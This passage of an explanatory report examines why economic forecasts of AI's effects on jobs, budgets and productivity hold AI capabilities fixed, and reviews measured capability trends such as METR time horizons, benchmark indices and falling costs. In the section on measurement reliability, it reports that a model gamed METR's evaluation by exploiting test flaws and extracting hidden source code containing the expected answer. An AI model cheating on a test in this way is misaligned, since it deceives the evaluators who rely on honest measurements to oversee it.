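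The categories are also relative, because BLS ranks occupations against each other within each source. An improvement that helped equally with every occupation would leave the ranking unchanged. BLS warns that the categories are not a forecast of employment, wages or adoption. They supplement the projections and are not an input to them, but BLS has used exposure scores, including those from Eloundou's team, to decide which occupations to research. Old ratings can therefore affect the projections by influencing which occupations BLS researches.

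State governments build their own projections on the national ones from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), so they inherit its assumptions. For example, the Oregon Employment Department's *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon* explains that the state's projections adopt the BLS assumption of gradual change. Students and career counsellors use both state and national projections to judge which jobs will be in demand.

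### The budget office counts the AI already in production

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the economic forecast behind the US government's official budget projections. Its growth model includes a projection of TFP (CBO, 2025), and AI affects the forecast through that projection. In *CBO's Current View of the Economy From 2026 to 2028*, finalised on 3 December 2025, CBO (2026) expects generative AI adoption to support growth in 2027 and 2028.

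The full outlook followed in February 2026 and runs to 2036. Third Way, a think tank, reports that CBO now expects TFP to grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster over the next decade because of AI investment and use. The previous year's outlook did not highlight AI. Over ten years the increase adds up to about 1%, somewhat more than Acemoglu's 0.66% and less than the Penn Wharton estimate of 1.5% by 2035. AEI notes that even with this increase, CBO expects the economy to grow only 1.8% a year, partly because of lower immigration.

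Unusually, the outlook specifies which AI produces this gain. Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quotes CBO as expecting benefits from "the generative AI applications currently in production". Their effects are gradual because businesses take years to integrate new technology. CBO (2026) also attributes the faster productivity growth to wider adoption in its official summary. If developers keep releasing a new generation of AI every 11 to 18 months, as they have recently, seven to twelve will come out from December 2025 to the end of 2036.

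CBO also says that AI might speed up the creation of new products and new tasks for workers, or might only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades. The general productivity trend, to which CBO adds the 0.1 points, may therefore already include some improvement in AI. But CBO, unlike BLS, aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so a reader can reasonably take its AI assumption as a judgement about what is likely. On that reading, CBO allows for little extra productivity growth from better models.

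Some critics think it is premature to count even this small gain. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, argues that slower growth in labour, not technology, accounts for all of the recent rise in US productivity growth. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of TFP, which removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Huxiu's Chinese summary (2026) of the article adds that none of six measures of AI use helped to explain which industries improved. A better explanation was that companies had kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic and later let the surplus go.

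Federal Reserve Board staff came to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI's effect on productivity appeared small so far, and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI. This is good evidence against crediting AI with the growth of the past few years, but much weaker evidence against CBO's assumption, because a gain of 0.1 points a year that builds up gradually would be almost impossible to detect by 2026.

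According to Huxiu's summary, even a 0.1-point change in annual labour productivity growth would change federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. CBO assumes that AI's effect on productivity growth will be roughly 0.1 point.

### Central banks often borrow the assumption

The paper by Carollo and colleagues studies current effects rather than projecting future ones. It does list continued improvement in the core technology as one of three features of a general-purpose technology, along with wide use and related inventions, and suggests that AI has all three.

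The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) looked further ahead in 2024, modelling how an extra 1.5 points of productivity growth a year would affect output and inflation. By Cunningham's account, GDP is almost 30% higher after ten years than it would be without AI. The BIS borrowed the 1.5-point figure partly from Goldman, so its model rests in part on Goldman's March 2023 judgement that AI would reach level 4. The European Central Bank paper borrowed from Acemoglu instead.

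### How far the pattern holds

| Forecast | Date | AI assumed | Horizon | Improvement allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Office tasks up to level 4 of 7, beyond the AI of the day | Ten years from wide adoption | Only in alternative scenarios |
| McKinsey | June 2023 | Estimated dates for matching human capabilities | Up to 2060 | Yes |
| BIS | 2024 | None stated; growth figure from earlier work | Ten years | Not stated |
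| World Economic Forum | January 2025 | Whatever each employer expects | 2030 | Up to the employer |
| McKinsey | November 2025 | Technologies demonstrated by 2025 | Present, with a value estimate for 2030 | No |
| CBO | February 2026 | Generative AI applications in production | 2036 | Not in the AI estimate, except perhaps through the general trend |
| BLS | August 2026 | Technology advancing as in the past | 2035 | Yes, at the historical rate |

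Only CBO and McKinsey's 2025 report clearly assume the AI of their own day, so it is too strong to say that forecasters usually do. Goldman assumed better AI, and *GATE* and the growth model by Korinek and Suh go much further than Goldman.

The table supports a weaker version of the claim, that few prominent forecasts set out when AI will become able to do more. Of the seven listed, only McKinsey's from 2023 does. The other forecasters assume a single level of AI capability, extend the economy's past rate of progress, or leave the question to someone else. Seven prominent forecasts are too few to give a percentage for the whole field, but they include the official US projections for jobs and the federal budget.

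## Why do forecasters hold capabilities fixed?

Forecasters have given some of the reasons themselves. Acemoglu applied a figure for computer vision to all of AI because he had no other source, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) declined to guess how AI would affect different industries because it had no data. Critics have proposed other causes, including people's tendency to underestimate fast growth. Psychologists have good evidence for that tendency, but none of the experiments described here tested forecasts of AI.

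### Trials need a model that already exists

Researchers can measure how much time AI saves only by having people work with a released model, and usage data also exist only for released models. Every measured saving therefore describes an older model, sometimes a much older one, as in the writing trial included in Acemoglu's average.

| Date | Step | Time since the model's release |
|---|---|---|
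| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 | – |
| March 2023 | Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang post the results of their writing trial | About 3 months |
| July 2023 | The journal *Science* publishes the trial | About 7 months |
| April 2024 | Acemoglu uses the result in his working paper | About 16 months |

Sixteen months is about the length of a model generation. By April 2024, GPT-4 was more than a year old and Anthropic had released Claude 3, so the forecast started roughly one generation behind, before Acemoglu assumed anything about the next ten years. The trial was quick because it ran online with short tasks, and about 13 of the 16 months passed between the first results and their reuse.

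We can't infer a typical delay from one case, and some delays are much longer. For example, the exposure categories that BLS published in August 2026 draw on ratings that Eloundou's team released 41 months earlier, in March 2023.

Forecasts use results from older models because nobody can run trials on future ones. That is a weaker reason to hold those results constant for a decade, because researchers can measure improvement by giving people the same tasks with models of different ages, as Merali did. Task times in that experiment fell by 8% a year. Nobody knows whether that rate will last, but it was measured, just as the 27% saving in Acemoglu's formula was.

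### Economists have no standard measure of capability

Growth models need numbers, but people who forecast AI progress often use terms that aren't quantities, such as "strong AI", "transformative AI" or "superintelligence". Cunningham writes that the field has no standard way of defining what AI can do. He thinks METR's time horizon is probably the best concrete measure available, because it at least lets economists ask what would happen once AI can do a task that takes a person a month.

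The time horizon still has to be converted into a share of the economy's tasks. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* does this with one bold assumption, that the share of an occupation's tasks taking a person at least T hours is proportional to 1/T. Each doubling of the time horizon then halves the share of tasks that AI cannot do. If the time horizon doubles every six months, an AI that can do half of the tasks in an occupation will be able to do about 97% of them two years later:

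1 − ½ × (½)⁴ = 31/32

The post describes its assumption as "very rough and not really justified". It also notes that the automated share of tasks has grown slowly and steadily over the past 80 years, which is very different from the result of this calculation. Anyone who uses the time horizon in an economic model has to choose a rule of this kind, and the forecast will depend heavily on that choice.

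The people who could build better tools also work mostly in separate fields. Cunningham observes that a number of people have published explicit forecasts of AI capabilities, but far fewer have forecast their effects on wages, employment or GDP. In October 2025, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but little change in the economy. They may have concluded that the progress won't matter much, or the forecasts may reflect uncertainty and disagreement among them.

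Some economists may also consider future AI outside their subject. In *Economists, mobilize*, the blogger joelbkr urges economists to work on it and expects many to reply that they have little to contribute. But some have begun to study it. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set out nine "Grand Challenges" for economists, including growth, innovation and income distribution.

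Forecasters do lack tools, but that can't be the whole explanation, because *GATE* and Korinek and Suh's growth model both let capabilities grow without an agreed way to measure them. Forecasting this way takes more work and more guesses, which probably discourages many forecasters.

### Official forecasters have good reason to trust old trends

US GDP per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* points out that electrification, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet all left that rate roughly unchanged. The computing power of chips has grown by about 40% a year for decades, while the economy has kept growing at its usual rate. A government agency that raised its projections for every promising technology would probably have been less accurate than one that extended the trend.

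This record supports BLS more than it supports Acemoglu. Those earlier technologies kept improving throughout the 150 years, so the trend that BLS extends already includes technical progress. A forecaster who adds up the savings from the AI of 2023 leaves out later improvements, and steady past growth doesn't justify leaving them out.

Forecasters may also worry about being wrong alone. John Maynard Keynes remarked in 1936 that failing in a conventional way does less harm to a reputation than succeeding in an unconventional one. Studies of other kinds of forecasting offer evidence of this. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts of company earnings, even when the two groups were equally accurate. Owen Lamont (2002) found that economic forecasters made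 more extreme predictions as they became older and better established, as one would expect if beginners have more to lose.

A bank that predicts an enormous effect from AI disagrees with financial markets as well as its competitors. Asset prices do not seem to reflect an expectation of dramatic change, though Cunningham warns that they are hard to interpret. But nobody has shown that concern for reputation shapes forecasts about AI. The IMF and the European Central Bank may have reused Acemoglu's framework simply because it was convenient. Even if reputation does explain why forecasters hold capabilities fixed, that is no reason to believe the resulting numbers.

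### People underestimate exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published an experiment in which people continued a rapidly growing series by intuition. One series gave a pollution index for five successive years, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and participants estimated the index five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth.

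A simple model fits these answers. If the true series is *e*^(*bx*), it grows by a factor of *e*^*b* at each step. People continued it as though the factor were α*e*^(β*b*), with α at or slightly above 1 and β, the fraction of the exponent they accounted for, typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would continue the pollution series from 148 to only about 400.

The same error would lead people to greatly underestimate AI progress. At METR's slower rate, the time horizon grows about 13-fold in two years, but someone who perceived only a fifth of the exponent would expect it to grow 1.7-fold. This is only an illustration, because β varied with the series and with how the experimenters presented it.

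Wagenaar and Han Timmers later reported that giving people more data points did not improve their extrapolations (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, 1978). People did better when the series shrank. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), about a quarter of participants extrapolated shrinking numerical series correctly. A chart of the falling price of a given level of AI performance might therefore mislead fewer people than a chart of rising performance, although nobody seems to have tested this.

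In another experiment, in March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. According to *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average, and their estimates formed nearly a straight line. The estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Someone who imagines AI progress as a straight line could make the same errors, expecting too much at first and too little later.

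The bias also appears in household finance. In 1983, interviewers for a national US survey asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments. People estimated the total they would repay, then the interest rate it implied. The average estimate of the total was about $1,350. Stango and Zinman calculated in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* that this implied an annual rate of 57%, but the most common estimate of the rate was 18%. Of the people who got the rate wrong, more than 99% underestimated it.

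The calculation is harder than it looks because the buyer pays off part of the debt every month. If the total is $1,200, the extra $200 is only 20% of the price, but the annual rate is about 35%. Even when guesses were compared with the extra payment as a simple percentage of the price, people who guessed too low outnumbered those who guessed too high by more than ten to one.

Stango and Zinman (2009) later argued in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* that the tendency to treat exponential growth as linear explains both this error and people's underestimates of how much their savings will grow. Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. However, the furniture question doesn't test growth bias alone. In the earlier version, Stango and Zinman thought that many people had probably anchored on familiar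 market rates, such as those on credit cards.

### Would economists make the same mistake?

Economists understand compound growth, and most of them would use a spreadsheet to calculate it. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth. Those who knew more mathematics or saw the data on a logarithmic scale made smaller errors. METR plots its time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line.

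Training may not entirely stop people from underestimating exponential growth. Cordes, Foltice and Langer argue in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that a calculator corrects arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how growth works, and people in their experiment greatly overestimated their own accuracy. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and treats it as a reminder that even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics. Later experiments found the same bias, so the general result does not depend on that study. However, the very large errors it reported are a poor guide to how large an economist's errors would be.

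The experiments also studied a different mistake. Their participants knew that the series was growing and guessed too low, whereas forecasters who hold capabilities fixed usually leave growth out on purpose. Growth bias might explain why these forecasters consider the omission harmless, since someone who expects AI to become 1.7 times better will worry less about leaving out that improvement than someone who expects it to become 13 times better.

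Better evidence on professionals would come from forecasts that economists make for a living. Sean Campbell and Steven Sharpe, economists at the Federal Reserve, examined surveys of professional forecasts from about 1990 to 2006 in a 2009 paper. The forecasters were predicting monthly US statistics, such as consumer prices and retail sales, shortly before their release. Campbell and Sharpe modelled each consensus forecast as a weighted average:

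forecast = λ × unbiased expectation + (1 − λ) × average of recent months

If λ is 1, forecasters do not anchor on the past. Suppose λ is 0.8, the recent average is 100 and the evidence points to 200. The forecast will be 180, and the actual figure will tend to be higher. Campbell and Sharpe found predictable errors of this kind for many of the statistics. Interest rates responded only to the unpredictable part of the error, so bond traders apparently corrected for the bias.

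Dieter Hess and Sebastian Orbe disputed the finding in 2013. They argued that the anchoring was a statistical artefact that appears when analysts know more than the test allows for, and they showed that correcting the forecasts for the supposed bias did not improve them. The evidence that professional economists anchor is therefore weaker than the evidence that ordinary people underestimate exponential growth. Forecasting retail sales also differs from forecasting AI's effect on productivity, because sales forecasters learn within days whether they were right, while productivity forecasters may wait ten years. Slow feedback probably makes anchoring harder to correct, but that can't be tested with monthly forecasts.

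### Mistaking the current kind of AI for AI in general

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that economists, when describing AI, have repeatedly mistaken the strengths of the latest systems for permanent features of the technology.

His earliest example is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how many jobs computers could take over. They wrote that what a computer can do ultimately depends on whether a programmer can write rules for every situation. Over the next decade, deep learning produced systems that learn from examples and do many tasks without anyone writing such rules or understanding their internal calculations.

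By the late 2010s, the most successful AI systems used data to predict a label or a number, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. *Prediction Machines* (2018), a book by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, treated AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Models that write text and code and produce images came next, and "generative AI" became the usual name for the field. Erdil expects this name to mislead people in the same way, by leading them to picture future AI as cheaper and better chatbots and image generators.

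He also reproduces a table of what AI could do, from a 2016 article by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The table leaves out answering questions, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were all prominent uses of AI by 2025. Someone who assumed in 2016 that AI would keep getting better at the tasks it lists would have missed all five.

Erdil applies this to Acemoglu's forecast, which he considers reasonable for improved large language models. He objects that over ten years AI will also learn to do things that current systems can't do at all, and he expects most of the economic gains to come from those.

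The history is persuasive about the direction of the error, but Erdil chose the examples after seeing how they turned out. Frey and Osborne also fit his argument poorly. They expected machine learning to take computers well beyond routine work, and they put 47% of US jobs at high risk, far more than most later forecasts. They were wrong mainly about which tasks would resist automation, since they counted creative work among the hardest to automate. An outdated picture of AI can therefore make a forecast too high as well as too low. *Prediction Machines* can also be defended, because a language model does work by predicting the next word, but knowing that would not have helped anyone in 2018 foresee that such a model could write software.

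Forecasters can change their framing, too. Agrawal, one of the book's authors, later helped to write the research agenda on transformative AI.

Erdil's warning about present capabilities concerns forecasts more than a few years ahead, and he thinks extending a trend is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do. Describing AI as today's systems with improvements is more defensible in a company's plan for the next 12 to 24 months than in a forecast to 2034. It still carries some risk, because a new method can arrive within that time. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 sharply raised language models' performance in mathematics.

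### What can be said for measured inputs

The best argument for using current AI is that other people can check the numbers. Arnon could spot the tasks Acemoglu left out because the ratings and their definitions were public. Anyone who doubts the 23% can look up the price of computing it is based on. Readers can check much less of a forecast that AI will double the saving per task by 2030.

Experts can also do badly when they predict effects that nobody has measured. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. The scientists did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse. An economist might reasonably conclude that assuming no change is safer than trusting an expert's guess about future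 AI.

The comparison is limited, though, because "no effect" is a good guess about an experiment when most interventions do very little, but AI models have improved every year since the first of the forecasts discussed here. The equivalent simple rule for AI would be that models will keep improving at the recent rate. Forecasters treat any other series with a trend, such as population, the same way.

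Sceptics also have grounds to distrust the people who predict the fastest progress. Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (NBER, 2024) cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected superintelligence "within a few thousand days", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected transformative AI by 2027 or sooner. Both are chief executives of companies that raise money on such expectations. AI's promoters have been wrong before. Herbert Simon, for example, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

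These are good reasons to discount what developers say about the future, but they matter less for measurements of what models have already done. METR and Epoch AI publish such measurements and don't sell models. Someone who ignores every statement by Altman and Amodei can still see that the time horizon has grown. Failed promises of human-level AI are also poor evidence against a much smaller claim, such as that the saving per task will be somewhat larger in two years.

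Uncertainty about how much AI will improve is not a reason to forecast zero improvement. A sceptic might think the labour saving in Acemoglu's formula is equally likely to stay at 27% or to reach 40%, the result of the writing trial. The average is 33.5%, which raises the ten-year gain in total factor productivity from 0.66% to about 0.82% (0.046 × 0.335 × 0.535). Zero improvement would be the best estimate only if the sceptic ruled out better models or thought AI was as likely to get worse as to get better. Getting worse is unlikely, because companies can usually keep using an older model, or a comparable one, when a new one disappoints.

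## How much do capabilities change in 12 to 24 months?

METR updated its time-horizon measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public AI models on skills that matter for AI research and development. METR needed new tasks because the best models could do most of the old ones. Since May, METR had warned on its web page of latest results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

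Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This time horizon, the length of the tasks models can finish measured in human working time, is doubling about every 3.6 months.

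In March 2025, METR first estimated the doubling time at seven months. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in one year and 2^(24/*d*) in two. The table also includes two estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
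| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 48 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 300 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 100 times |

A forecast that holds AI fixed for two years leaves out a hundredfold increase in the time horizon, according to the newest estimate. The estimate with the slowest growth still implies an elevenfold increase.

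The newest doubling time, 3.6 months or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024, so it doesn't show that progress is still speeding up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about the January estimates, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of spending on computing. But METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, and that alone could explain the difference.

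Individual models have improved at a similar pace. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had one of about 12 hours, though METR measured the two models on different tasks. If a company had based a two-year plan on Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its release, the plan would still have about two months left.

### How reliable are these numbers?

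METR knows the growth rate better than it knows any single model's time horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few very long tasks and that Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of the test, so it is hard to tell how much better the model might be.

METR's figures for how long people take are also less reliable for the long tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Most of the human completion times in the November update are estimates too.

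METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when few people tried the task or none succeeded. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Allowing for the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

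The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every horizon 2.3 times too long doesn't affect how fast the horizons grow, and at the current pace it equals only about four months of progress. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

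METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty increased roughly as METR assumes.

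Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, to the models of early 2025 look less impressive. It doesn't diminish later progress, because the early 2025 models had already passed 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

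Cheating can also distort a measurement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

### Why 100 times the task length is not 100 times the value

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the amount of work done. For example, METR counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An AI with a longer horizon can do harder tasks, but its economic value depends on how many of those tasks there are and what people would pay for them.

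The rule of thumb from *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, that each doubling of the horizon halves the share of tasks AI cannot do, shows how large the difference can be. An AI that can do half of an occupation's tasks could do 99.5% of them after a hundredfold increase:

1 − ½ × 1/100 = 0.995

A horizon 100 times as long only doubles the share of tasks. Even that is an overestimate, because the rule assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI.

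METR gives several reasons why task length isn't the only thing that matters. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and results a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The human completion times also come from people who were new to the task, as a freelancer would be. An employee who knows the project might finish a task that METR counts as eight hours long in much less time.

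In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* described the best models as unable to reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then new, could complete about half of the software tasks that took a skilled person an hour.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a more direct estimate of how much a better model helps a worker. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the better model made them 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain from replacing one 2026 model with another, and it came on top of any time Opus 4.6 already saved. But the study tested only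 one programming task, so the result may not apply to other work.

Many uses of AI also require a success rate well above 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, quotes METR's original results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR finds that both horizons grow at very similar rates. If the 50% horizon stays about 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, and both keep doubling at the current rate, models will be able to do a task of a given length 80% of the time about nine months after they can first do it 50% of the time. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

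The 50% success rate that defines a model's horizon is an average across tasks, some of which the model completes reliably. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that finds out which of its tasks a model reliably completes can use it for those without waiting for a better one.

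### Other measures of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on benchmark scores, not on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. At the earlier rate, a five-point increase would have taken about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days.

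A forecaster who used the best model of September 2024 would thus be at least 28 ECI points behind two years later. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, which always stand for the same amount of change. A five-point increase at the top of the ECI may be more or less useful than one lower down. The ECI is good evidence that models keep improving across many tests, but a forecaster can't convert its points into productivity without another assumption.

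Progress has also accelerated inside Anthropic, which has its own version of the index. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises an outside review by METR, where she works, though she did not take part in the review. Capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous 12 months, and AI's contribution to research is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued.

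Outsiders can't check that explanation. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the explanation is right, a forecast that extends the average trend of the past few years will be too low.

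The cost of AI has changed even more than the scores. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than average. It dropped 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

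Falling costs matter for forecasts that reuse the 23% figure from Svanberg and colleagues. A 13-fold fall is a decline of 92% a year, compared with 50% in their fastest simulation. The comparison isn't exact, because their rates cover the whole cost of an AI system, including engineers and data, while Epoch AI's covers only the cost of running a model. If running the model is a tenth of a firm's total cost, making it free to run would save the firm just 10%. Language models need less custom engineering than the vision systems of 2023, so running them probably makes up a larger share of the total cost.

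On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing and data, would suggest a slowdown.

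This measure doesn't depend on a supply of sufficiently hard tasks or on accurate estimates of how long tasks take people. But it comes from a single company, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much more useful a model becomes when its loss falls by a given amount. It is best read as a sign that the underlying models are still improving, and that recent gains in task performance don't come only from training on the kinds of task that appear in tests.

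### What AI can do now that it couldn't in late 2024

By early 2026, AI agents could build large pieces of software from a detailed specification. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra lists a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run) and a new version of a very large game. Each would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people expected and better than the models' measured time horizons would suggest. In late 2024, the best models often failed at programming tasks that take a person an hour.

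AI can also do original research in mathematics. The best models of late 2024 did well on competition problems, which have known answers, but they had not settled any famous open question. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

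Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Programming and mathematics suit it well because a computer can run a program against tests and mathematicians can check a proof step by step. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all weighted towards these two fields, and cautions that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. A fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before the change.

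### Progress on ordinary work and judgement is slower

Employees at AI companies give models work that is messier than benchmark tasks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on this work than on the tasks in METR's original test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how much worse. By Faisal's account, the 80% time horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that METR's method would give horizons 33 times as long for the OpenAI models and 41 times as long for the Google models, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

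The exact ratios are uncertain. Naam did not have METR results for these models, so he converted their ECI scores into time horizons. Using an 80% horizon could also distort the ratios, as he discusses, because even a perfect model could not reach 80% if more than a fifth of employees' requests were impossible or too vague. But the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and OpenAI's own comparison supports the same conclusion.

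Forecasts depend on whether AI's performance on real work lags behind the benchmarks by a fixed interval or improves more slowly. At the current doubling time, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress. If performance on real work follows the same curve with that delay, the models of mid-2028 will do as well on real work as today's models do on METR's tasks. METR's research on other fields supports a fixed lag, since it found similar exponential trends that start from different levels. Naam's data suggest slower improvement, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less between June and October than it would have on METR's trend, but four months of data from one company are too little to settle the question.

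Epoch AI tested six models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model below that standard can still save an employee time, so the result is stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will soon replace such staff than against forecasts that it will help them.

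Judgement has been among the slowest abilities to improve. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of fast timelines, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

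AI's judgement has improved somewhat. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate how quickly AI's judgement is improving.

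## How can capabilities one to two years ahead be forecast?

Most forecasts of AI capabilities extend a trend in test results. Forecasters can also extrapolate from the computing power and research behind new models, ask informed people, or reason from what the human brain needs to do the same work. Developers' unreleased models and building plans give some advance notice. These approaches fail in different circumstances, so using more than one is worthwhile.

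### Extending the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon and a way of projecting it:

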